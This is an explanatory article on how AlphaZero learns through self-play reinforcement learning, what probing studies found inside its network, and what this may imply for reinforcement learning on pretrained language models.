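# What reinforcement learning from scratch builds inside game-playing networks such as AlphaZero, and what it implies for language models

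## How AlphaZero learns and how researchers examine its network

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. The AI company DeepMind introduced it in December 2017. Earlier chess programs relied on rules and scores that human experts had refined over decades. AlphaZero instead learned by reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a system acts, receives rewards, and is adjusted to earn more of them. It learned from scratch, starting from random values and without human games to copy. It trained through self-play, playing both sides of each game. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

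AlphaZero's central component is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody wrote chess strategy into those weights or trained them on human play, so any structure in the network must come from the game, the training procedure and the network's design. That makes AlphaZero a useful test case for what reinforcement learning (RL) builds on its own. Large language models, by contrast, learn from human text first and go through RL afterwards. Whether enough RL would displace what they learned from text is an open question, and AlphaZero is one of the few systems in which researchers can look for evidence.

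### The training loop

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write the network as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is a position and θ is the network's weights. The network has two outputs. The policy head gives p, a probability for each move, and the value head gives v, the expected result of the game from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

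1. The weights start at random values, so p and v are noise.
2. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which tries out continuations with the network as a guide. In training, each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of play, favouring moves with few visits so far, a high probability from the policy head, and good values further down the line. At the end of the line the network evaluates the position, and that value enters the averages for the moves that led there.
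3. The share of visits that each move received becomes a new set of move probabilities, π. The program picks its move from π. Some random noise in the search keeps the games varied.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
5. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that, for positions from these games, p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
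6. The updated network plays new games, and the cycle repeats.

The adjustment in step 5 reduces a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted one. The term −πᵀ log p is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities, π, and the network's, p. To compute it, multiply the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, add up the results, and change the sign. The cross-entropy is smallest when p equals π. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a constant c. It keeps the weights small to guard against overfitting, which is called regularisation.

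Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the 800 simulations visit them 600, 150 and 50 times. Then π is roughly (0.75, 0.19, 0.06). If the policy head had given (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the cross-entropy is about 1.41, using natural logarithms. A perfect match would give 0.70, the lowest value possible for this π. If the value head predicted 0.2 and the player to move goes on to win, the value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Each update adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average of these two terms over 4,096 positions.

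The formula uses no human moves. At first, the only real information comes from the results of finished games, which the rules determine. The value head learns some of this information and gives the search better values, so the search's visit counts become better targets for the policy head. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 updates on 44 million self-play games. This took about nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games.

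### What "from scratch" leaves in

AlphaZero's learning "from scratch" still relies on some built-in knowledge. Silver and colleagues list it, and the largest item is the rules of the game. During search, the program uses the rules as an exact simulator. It can compute the position that follows any move, tell whether the game is over, and score it if so. The program also uses the rules to set the policy head's probability for every illegal move to zero, then rescales the rest, so the network doesn't have to learn which moves are legal.

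The board's shape is built in as well. For chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8. Separate grids mark where each side has each type of piece, for the current position and the seven before it. Others record castling rights, repeated positions and move counts. The output is also laid out as a grid, with 73 possible moves from each of the 64 squares, or 4,672 in all. Between input and output, the network uses convolutions, small filters that apply the same calculation at every square. This design suits Go, where the rules are the same all over the board, but it fits chess less well, since pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board in a single move. The grid layout of the moves seems to matter little. When Silver and colleagues replaced it with a flat list for chess and shogi, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

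The amount of random noise in AlphaZero's search depends on how many legal moves a typical position has. Games that reach a maximum length are stopped and, in chess and shogi, scored as draws.

AlphaZero started without any strategy. Stockfish at the time had hand-made scores for material, pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces, along with a book of openings and tables of solved endgames, while AlphaZero had none of these. "From scratch" therefore means learning without human examples or advice, but on a problem that people had already specified completely.

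### Activations, concepts and probes

The most detailed study of the chess network is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik. They trained AlphaZero for a million updates and saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. They analyzed the network by itself, without the search.

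The body of that network is a chain of 20 residual blocks. Each block takes the numbers from the block before, computes a correction and adds it on:

zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹))

Here zˡ is the output of block l (not the game result z), gˡ is a pair of convolutions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output is an 8 by 8 by 256 array of numbers called activations, with 256 for each square and 16,384 in total. The activations differ for every position, while the weights stay fixed after training. Each filter covers only a square and its immediate neighbours, so information spreads across the board step by step, and the network needs several blocks to detect that a bishop in one corner attacks the opposite corner.

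People can't interpret sixteen thousand numbers directly, so researchers look for concepts they already understand. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple example is the bishop pair, which has the value 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Chess players generally like to keep both bishops because together they cover squares of both colors.

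The researchers train a linear probe to test whether the activations encode this concept. The probe multiplies each of the 16,384 activations by a separate weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the player has the bishop pair. Training the probe does not change AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games, selected examples so that half were positive for each yes-or-no concept, and penalised large weights so that each probe would rely on few activations. They scored the probes on positions not used to train them, where a score of 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means always right. Repeating this for every block and many checkpoints shows where in the network, and when in training, a concept becomes easy for a linear probe to detect.

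A high score can be trivial if a linear probe could achieve it on the raw input, before the network has computed anything. For example, one input grid marks the player's own bishops, so a probe can detect the bishop pair by checking whether the grid's 64 entries add up to two. This works in nearly every position; the exception is when a player has promoted a pawn to a second bishop on the same colour of square. Detecting whether a player can capture the opponent's queen is harder, and no weighted sum of the input entries does it reliably, because the answer depends on which pieces stand where and which squares between them are empty.

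For this reason McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the input itself, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept. The input already contains all the information about a position, so the network cannot add any, but it can put that information into a form that a simple calculation can pick up. A representation, in this sense, is information in the activations that later layers can readily use. When a probe does much better on the activations than on the input, the blocks in between have probably helped put the information into that form.

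Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used a different control to study an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain across the board. They scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information but made the boards meaningless as Hex positions. They counted only how much more accurate a probe was on the real boards than on the scrambled ones.

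### Why a successful probe does not show use

Even if a probe on block 10 detects the bishop pair perfectly after all these controls, the bishop pair may have no effect on AlphaZero's moves. Residual blocks pass their input along by default, so information can travel through the network without any later calculation depending on it. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the bishop pair instead. Players who still have both bishops tend to have more pieces left, and a probe can use that correlation. Testing on new positions does not rule this out if the same correlation holds there.

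Language research provides direct evidence that probes can detect information a network doesn't need for its task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where some linguistic property never varied. The property was useless for the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations. Belinkov points out that the probe and the network are trained separately. A probe's accuracy measures what information is available in the activations, not what the network does with it.

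A causal intervention tests more directly whether the network uses the information a probe detects. For the bishop pair, a researcher could run the network on a position up to block 10, shift the activations just enough that the probe no longer detects the pair, and then run the remaining blocks. If the network relies on this information, v should fall a little, or the preferred moves should change in a way that makes sense in chess. A random shift of the same size gives a baseline. Similar experiments on language models have had mixed results. Belinkov describes one by Giulianelli and colleagues in which shifts guided by a probe for singular and plural improved a model's performance on sentences designed to test verb agreement, a sign that the model used the information. Elazar and colleagues instead erased properties such as parts of speech, and found that erasing a property that probes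 detected easily did not necessarily do much damage to the model's performance.

Interventions also have weaknesses. McGrath and colleagues warn that edited activations may not match any real position, in which case the later blocks can produce nonsense. A large change in the output is therefore weak evidence unless it is the change we would expect from editing that concept. No change is also inconclusive, because the network may store the same information elsewhere. Editing the board avoids artificial activations but changes several concepts at once. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, a queen shields its own king from attack, so moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

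Behavioural tests partly address this problem. Lovering and colleagues built Hex boards on which the agent would lose unless it responded correctly to a particular pattern, and checked whether it did. Passing shows that the agent can act on the pattern, but not which activations are responsible. Their study included no causal interventions, and McGrath and colleagues say their own probes measure only correlation.

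### Language models: pretraining, RL, and two possible outcomes

A language model also starts from random weights, but its first stage of training, pretraining, uses a large body of mostly human text. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and the result is called a base model. The pretraining loss resembles the policy term in AlphaZero's loss, but its target is the token that actually came next instead of the search's preferences. Developers can then apply RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced that name. One example is R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Despite its name, R1-Zero started from the weights of a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple rules rewarded correct results and the required format. Training then made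 the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to their distance from the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are correct and format plays no role, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

RL could either reuse or replace the mechanisms that pretraining built, where a mechanism is the internal computation by which a network produces a behaviour. In reuse, RL redirects existing mechanisms, for instance by triggering them more often or in new combinations. In replacement, RL builds new mechanisms that take over the work of the old ones. In principle, researchers can tell which happened by disabling the old mechanism in the trained model. The behaviour should suffer if RL reused that mechanism and survive if RL replaced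 it. Some theory points towards reuse. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a simplified form of post-training in which the model earns reward but is penalised for straying from its pretrained version, and finds that the outcome is a reweighted version of the pretrained model's distribution. However, that result concerns outputs, and different mechanisms can produce the same output. The penalty can also be a weak constraint in practice, since DeepSeek-AI reset the reference point to the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. There are also mixed cases. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) studies whether RL can compress several steps from pretraining into a single new one. Even if the resulting behaviour looks new, this counts as reuse until the model no longer needs the old components.

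## Three views of what AlphaZero implies for language models

Researchers disagree about how far AlphaZero's success without human examples carries over to language models. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero research, and Richard Sutton predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from experience will overtake learning from human data. Other researchers think RL mostly brings out abilities a language model already acquired in pretraining. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that which view is right depends on what the base model can already do.

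### Experience can overtake human data

Silver and Sutton start by arguing that imitating humans limits what a model can learn. A model trained on human text can become competent at a huge range of tasks, but the text doesn't contain theorems nobody has proved or technologies nobody has invented. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, AI developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the data that could improve a strong model. Human feedback also limits learning. If an expert scores an answer by how good it looks, before anyone has acted on it, the system can't learn a strategy that the expert undervalues.

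Their alternative is data that a system generates by acting and observing the results. Unlike a fixed collection of text, such data can keep improving as the system improves. AlphaZero is one of their main precedents. They credit it with fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go, and say its gains from larger networks, more experience and longer thinking are potentially unlimited. A more recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. AlphaProof did not learn from scratch. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more through RL. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

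Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems did not get far beyond simulators, where problems are closed and the reward is precise. The field switched to language models because human text covers so many tasks, but they argue that it lost a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself. They think future systems can combine that ability with the breadth of language models, provided they learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, act through software and instruments as well as text, and receive rewards based on measured consequences.

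Much of this depends on where the rewards come from, since everyday life has no equivalent of checkmate. In one of their examples, a user asks for help getting fitter. A separate neural network turns that request into a reward, calculated from signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The calculation is then adjusted according to how satisfied the user is, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning. The assistant would also learn a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and use it to plan. For instance, it could predict how recommending that the user join a gym would affect their sleep.

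They also argue from history. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. It would have used Newton's mechanics if trained on material from 300 years ago, and quantum mechanics if trained on material from 50 years ago. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses and running experiments. A system that only imitates today's reasoning would inherit today's mistakes and have no way to find them.

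Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, had already drawn a related lesson from 70 years of AI research. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, though self-play had a larger role there. Sutton finds the pattern in speech recognition and computer vision too. Building in human knowledge helps in the short term, but progress then levels off, and a method that makes better use of growing computing power eventually overtakes it. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep scaling with computing power. He calls for "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

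This history counts less clearly against pretraining. Sutton mainly criticizes hand-designed rules and features, and he counts speech recognition systems trained on huge datasets among the successes. Pretraining is also a general method that improves with more computation. The case for moving beyond human text therefore rests more on the 2025 argument about the limits of human data than on the earlier failures of hand-built systems.

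Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on a stricter version of the idea. Fortune (2026) wrote that he is often considered one of RL's most dogmatic proponents because he argued that it was the only way to create AI that could surpass human knowledge. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. Silver's stated aim, quoted in The Decoder, is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

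The plan leaves out the human starting point that AlphaProof had. According to Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company will use no pretraining or imitation. Its system is meant to learn everything from basic motor skills to scientific breakthroughs by acting in "a world built to teach it". As a precedent, they cite AlphaGo Zero, which outplayed earlier versions of AlphaGo after DeepMind stopped training on human games. Huang and Lin are making a case for their own firm's investment, since they write for Sequoia, which co-led the funding round, and there is little yet to check their case against. Ineffable still had no product when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power in June 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

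Silver may not intend to compete directly with language models, at least at first. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, quotes him as saying that generative language, video and code are "in good hands". Partly for that reason, FutureSearch gives software agents only a 10% chance of being Ineffable's first result, compared with 33% for games or simulated environments and 23% for no result by the end of 2028.

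### The further step from capability to mechanisms

Silver and Sutton predict that systems that learn mainly from experience will outperform those that learn mainly from people. This is a claim about capability, and they do not go on to infer that enough RL on a language model would replace the mechanisms it acquired in pretraining. They come closest when they discuss reasoning in human language, where they write that "more efficient mechanisms of thought surely exist" and that a self-learning system could in principle discover or improve them. They also warn that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

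However, that passage is mainly about whether a system should reason in words, and a system could stop doing so while still relying on what it learned from text. Improving an existing mechanism would also count as reuse. Elsewhere they suggest that an agent could use a language model's internal computations to choose actions during planning, which would keep the pretrained mechanisms in use. Ineffable's plan doesn't require replacement either, since a system that skips pretraining has no pretrained mechanisms to replace.

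Silver and Sutton argue that better mechanisms exist. To conclude that these would replace the old ones, one must also assume that training can reach them from pretrained weights through a long series of small updates, and that the old mechanisms would then become unnecessary. AlphaZero is some evidence that better mechanisms exist, but it started from random weights, so it provides no direct evidence about either assumption.

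The strongest argument that RL will replace pretrained mechanisms with new ones would rest on scale. If RL eventually supplies a thousand times as much training data as people do, as it did with AlphaProof's proofs, even a slight advantage for a new mechanism has a long time to accumulate. But a pretrained mechanism that already earns some reward has a head start, and refining it may be easier than building a new one.

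### RL works with what pretraining supplied

The opposing view is that pretraining limits what RL can achieve. RL can only reward answers that the model writes, so R1-Zero learned nothing from questions it always got wrong. The base model therefore determines which problems RL can learn from at the start, and RL makes the successful answers more common.

The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving a certain problem in one attempt. Its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is over 99%. If RL raises the success rate per attempt to 90%, the model becomes far more useful, but its chance of success with 256 attempts barely changes. RL has made the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve.

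Qu summarises several studies that support this picture. Yue and colleagues found that base models often catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get enough attempts. Zhao and colleagues varied the mixture of pretraining data and found that, across RL algorithms and model sizes, RL concentrated each model's answers on patterns that its own mixture had established. Chen and colleagues define a model's coverage as the probability it gives to good answers. They show that coverage affects how well later training can work, and that a low pretraining loss alone does not guarantee high coverage.

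The ceiling can't be absolute, because a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however tiny. But RL can reward a correct answer only if it turns up during training. If the answer would appear once in a trillion samples and training draws a million, RL will almost certainly never reward it. Large values of k can also overstate the base model's ability, because with enough attempts it may guess a short answer without valid reasoning.

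The ceiling might also rise during training. Once RL has made one skill reliable, the model may start producing longer solutions that used to be too rare to matter, and RL can then reward those. Probably the most important disagreement about very large amounts of RL is whether this process soon stalls, as a firm ceiling would require, or continues long enough to take models far beyond pretraining. Each side has to support its answer with evidence.

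Reinforcement learning from random weights looks much harder to start in a language model than in AlphaZero. A chess position usually allows only a few dozen legal moves. Two players moving at random still finish their games, some by checkmate, so the network gets useful information from the beginning. A language model typically chooses from 100,000 or more tokens at every step, and no rule removes the nonsensical ones. With random weights it would write gibberish, and a program checking its answers would mark practically all of them wrong. The chance of a correct answer by luck shrinks exponentially with the answer's length. Even a correct answer would bring only one reward for the whole text, which wouldn't show which tokens had helped.

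Pretraining solves this problem by making sensible text likely. AlphaZero didn't need pretraining because the rules of chess limit the choices and guarantee a result. Ineffable would presumably need a substitute, perhaps training environments where even a beginner sometimes succeeds. But this argument shows only that RL on language needs a good starting point. A mechanism that is essential at the start of training could still become unnecessary and be replaced by the end.

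### The answer depends on the base model

Some results don't fit the idea that RL only amplifies what a model can already do. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues that Qu describes, models first learned functions f and g but never saw them combined. RL then taught the models to compute f(g(x)), and this ability carried over to other settings. Bansal and colleagues found that applying RL directly to pretraining checkpoints could improve results even when models had many attempts. The usual sequence, training on worked examples and then applying RL, tended only to make models favor answers they could already produce.

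Qu's explanation is that these studies started from models in different states. The framework describes a model's state on a given task with two measurements, both taken before RL begins. Full-solution support is the extent to which the model already produces complete, correct solutions. Qu estimates it for each problem as pass@K, where K is the largest number of attempts the researcher can afford. Atomic primitive coverage is the extent to which the model can carry out each of the steps, or primitives, that a solution requires. To measure it, a researcher breaks a correct solution into steps, gives the model the correct state before each one, and tells it which operation to perform. If q_j is the model's success rate on step j, then coverage for problem x is

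ĉ(x) = min_j q_j(x)

The formula takes the minimum because one unreliable step can spoil a whole solution. A model with success rates of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 on three steps has a coverage of 0.40. Another test gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and compares its success rate with its rate without them. A large improvement suggests that the model can perform the steps but has trouble choosing and combining them.

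The two measurements define three regimes, each with a different prediction for RL:

- In the amplification regime, support and coverage are both high. RL should make success on a single attempt much more likely but add little when the model gets many attempts. This is the pattern that Yue and colleagues found.
- In the composition-limited regime, coverage is high but complete solutions are rare. If training turns up enough successes to reward, RL should improve results with both one attempt and many. If it doesn't, the model needs examples of how to combine the steps, easier problems to begin with, or rewards for partial progress.
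- In the acquisition-limited regime, both are low. RL that rewards only correct final results will probably fail, and the model first needs training that teaches it the missing steps.

High support with low coverage would be odd, since the model would be solving problems while failing at the steps they supposedly require. Qu treats this as a sign of a measurement problem. For instance, the model may be using a different method or may have memorised the answers. The boundaries between regimes are not sharp, and Qu recommends choosing the thresholds before RL begins.

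Qu tested the framework on three small language models with a simple task. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 12345, F followed by G gives 53451, while G followed by F gives 23454. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each. Before RL, Qu trained some copies of each model on F alone and others on F and G separately. Some copies then saw 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the operations. All copies received the same 150 RL updates, using the group-based method that DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, and earned a reward only when every step was right. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after RL. The figures after RL are averages over three runs.

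| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.003 → 0.172 | 0.001 → 0.234 | 0.005 → 0.399 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.476 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.548 → 0.979 | 0.046 → 0.311 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.960 → 0.989 | 0.192 → 0.868 |

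The models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, yet before RL none of them solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Two of the three also learned nothing from RL. The exception was Gemma, which, according to its training logs, could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL. Those rare successes were apparently enough to get RL started.

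After 100 combined examples, RL raised Qwen3's pass@64 from 0.180 to 0.482. The model could then solve many problems it had previously failed in 64 attempts, so RL did more than make common answers more common. After 300 examples, pass@64 was already 0.893 before RL, and RL mostly improved pass@1, as the framework predicts for amplification.

In Qu's results, whether training could find some complete solutions to reward was a much better guide to whether RL would improve a model than coverage was. Models that saw only F and then 300 combined examples still failed almost completely when asked to perform G by itself. By the coverage measure they lacked a necessary skill, yet RL improved all three. The models with near-perfect coverage but no combined examples mostly failed to improve. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that coverage adds any predictive power. The models were also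 small and the task artificial, with steps much easier to identify than those of a real mathematical proof.

Qu does not discuss AlphaZero, but Qu's emphasis on reachable rewards helps explain why AlphaZero could start from random weights. AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is, and wins stay within reach from random play to superhuman play. For a language model given a fixed set of hard problems, rewards may be out of reach. Qu's experiment measures only behaviour, so it can't show whether a model that learns to combine F and G still uses its old mechanisms for each.

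### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions that researchers can investigate.

1. Does RL from scratch build structure that the network uses? Silver and Sutton's case is stronger if AlphaZero's network developed real knowledge of the game. If the network mostly memorised patterns and left the rest to the search, it would be a weaker precedent for systems that develop their own ways of thinking.

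2. Did search and dense feedback do the building? AlphaZero's network had the search's probabilities to learn from at every move, whereas R1-Zero got one reward per answer. If AlphaZero's internal structure depended on the more detailed feedback, ordinary RL on language models may not produce anything similar, even in very large amounts.

3. Does a start from human data persist? Some game-playing systems began by imitating people and then went through RL, which makes them a closer parallel to language models than AlphaZero is. Replacement would be more plausible if the influence of the human games faded with further training. A lasting influence would favour the view that RL keeps working with what it inherits.

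4. What does RL change in a pretrained model as its share of compute grows? If pretraining sets a firm ceiling, the model should go on depending on its old mechanisms however long RL continues. If replacement happens, that dependence should eventually disappear. Qu's framework suggests that the effects of RL will differ between tasks, even within the same model, according to which solutions the model could already reach.

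## Human concepts found in self-taught networks

To find out whether AlphaZero's network had learned real chess knowledge, researchers first looked for knowledge that people already had. Human concepts also appear in language models and image classifiers, but those networks may have picked them up from the human text or labels they were trained on. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls it an ideal independent test.

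McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network. These concepts mostly formed in the first half of its 20 blocks, and many emerged during the same short stretch of training. The second half of the network is much less well understood.

### Concepts, probes and scores

McGrath and colleagues took some of their concepts from the hand-written scoring formula of Stockfish 8, using the total score and its main components. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) explains what these components measure in a later version of Stockfish. Material adds up the values of the pieces, mobility counts the safe squares they can move to, and space measures how much of the centre a player holds securely. Other components cover king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues also wrote 116 concepts of their own. These include counts, such as the difference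 in the number of pawns, and yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player to move is in check or can capture the opponent's queen.

For every concept, block and checkpoint, they trained a separate probe to minimise

(g(z) − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

Here c is the concept's value in a position, z is the block's activations, and g(z) is the probe's prediction. The first term is averaged over the training positions. For a concept with a range of values, g(z) is the weighted sum w·z + b. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe converts that sum into a probability. The second term penalizes large weights and equals λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The researchers chose the λ that gave the best predictions on positions held out from training.

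Most probes trained on 100,000 positions, and the researchers scored all of them on another 30,000. The score for yes-or-no concepts is twice the accuracy minus one, so a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. For all other concepts the score is r²:

r² = 1 − Σ(cᵢ − ĉᵢ)² / Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²

The top sum adds up the probe's squared errors, where ĉᵢ is its prediction for position i. The bottom sum adds up the squared errors from always predicting the average, c̄. Suppose Stockfish scores four positions at 3, −1, 0 and 2, for an average of 1. The squared distances from the average are 4, 4, 1 and 1, which total 10. If the probe predicts 2, −1, 1 and 2, its squared errors are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which total 2. Then r² = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

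Besides the controls on the raw input and on random targets, McGrath and colleagues ran the probes on the network before any training. Even with random weights, the network mixes the input into thousands of new combinations, some of which could help a probe by accident, so only a score above the untrained network's is evidence that training had an effect. The probes for random targets scored zero at every block and checkpoint.

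### What the probes found

McGrath and colleagues report that, from 64,000 training steps on, a probe could predict Stockfish's total score from the network's activations after ten blocks with an r² above 0.75. The probe's squared errors were therefore less than a quarter as large as those from always guessing the average. Stockfish's formula draws on a lot of human thinking about chess, and a network that had only played itself contained much of the same information in an easily readable form.

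Many other concepts followed a similar pattern. Their scores stayed low throughout the network until about 32,000 training steps. From then on, scores rose steeply across the first few blocks and levelled off, typically by block 10. Because scores were low on the raw input and on the untrained network, the rise must come from training changing the activations. The levelling off suggests that the network finishes computing these concepts by about its halfway point. McGrath and colleagues think the later blocks either select moves or compute features not on their list.

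Two of Stockfish's terms became harder to decode as training went on. For threats, the match between AlphaZero's activations and Stockfish's formula improved for a while and then weakened as AlphaZero got stronger. Material became less predictable from the later blocks after about 100,000 steps. That decline is surprising because material is close to a weighted count of the pieces, which a probe can get from the raw input. One possible explanation is that the later blocks merge material into an overall judgement of the position, in which a queen that is about to be lost counts for little. For threats, AlphaZero may also have developed a better concept than Stockfish's. Probing cannot distinguish these explanations, because a falling score shows only that the activations match the human formula less well.

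Some concepts about pawns never became decodable. The network may still use them, since the information could be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights, so other researchers could not check these results directly. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated part of the study on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project whose volunteers donate computing power to generate self-play games. They chose models with AlphaZero's design of 20 residual blocks and probed 12 checkpoints for eight yes-or-no concepts. The plots closely resembled DeepMind's. The network first learned to represent whether it was in check, and soon afterwards threats to either queen. Concepts about pawns were clearest in the earlier blocks.

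The comparison used the general shape of the plots, because Leela's checkpoints do not correspond to particular AlphaZero checkpoints. It makes it unlikely that the original findings were a quirk of DeepMind's training runs, but it doesn't show how far they depend on the network's design or on the search, since Leela shares both. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, describes a small chess environment they built for groups without DeepMind's computing power. They used it to look for concepts in agents that taught themselves on boards of different sizes.

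### Signs of look-ahead

One of the yes-or-no concepts is whether the opponent is threatening checkmate in one move. McGrath and colleagues could decode it, and the decoding score kept rising through the whole network instead of levelling off halfway. They take this as a sign that the network represents some direct consequences of possible moves, at least one move ahead, which would be a modest form of look-ahead. But a network might also recognise a mating threat from the pattern of attacked squares around the king, without representing any particular move.

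McGrath and colleagues also examined the worst 0.05% of errors, or about 15 of the 30,000 test positions, made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10 after a million training steps. In 12 of these positions, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen in the course of an exchange.

The researchers suggest that the probe's largest errors come from a difference in how the two programs search. When Stockfish reaches an exchange of pieces, it searches deeper before applying its formula, so the formula doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to estimate how the exchange will turn out, and that estimate seems to affect the probe's prediction. If this is right, the largest errors occurred where the network had information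 that the human formula lacked.

Stockfish now uses a neural network to evaluate positions. *Unveiling Concepts* compared this network with Stockfish's hand-written formula and found that the network could detect certain threats without search, so the ability isn't unique to AlphaZero. However, probes and error patterns are only indirect evidence of look-ahead.

### The order of learning

A concept can be easy to decode and still have little to do with how the network judges a position. To study that relationship, McGrath and colleagues left the activations aside and tried to predict the output of the value head from the concepts themselves:

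v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values for a position, and w gives the weight of each. The tanh function maps the sum to a value between −1 and +1, the same range as the value head's output. In the simplest version, c contains only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the fitted weights were 0.1 for a pawn and 0.5 for a rook, with b equal to zero, the formula would predict tanh(0.5 − 0.1), or about 0.38, for a player who is a rook up and a pawn down.

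After 128,000 steps, the fitted weights were close to the values people commonly use, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. These numbers aren't in the rules of chess. AlphaZero's evaluations came to reflect them because having more valuable pieces helps win games.

The researchers then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's broader terms and repeated the fit at each checkpoint. At the start of training, none of the six weights differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space became reliably nonzero after 2,000 steps, and those for king safety, threats and mobility only after 8,000. Those three weights grew substantially from 32,000 steps, when many concepts also became decodable inside the network. These results are averages over three training runs.

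The sixth term, imbalance, gives a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, most notably the bishop pair. Its weight was small at 32,000 steps and then quickly fell back to about zero. Yet a probe could decode imbalance from the early blocks, though not from the last block, just before the policy and value heads. Imbalance therefore seems to be a human concept that the network represents but does not use directly in its evaluation. A study that probed only the early blocks might have concluded that AlphaZero relies on it.

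Kramnik assessed the same period of training from a chess player's perspective, before seeing the paper's other results. He studied games from 100-game matches between consecutive copies of AlphaZero, taken at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps.

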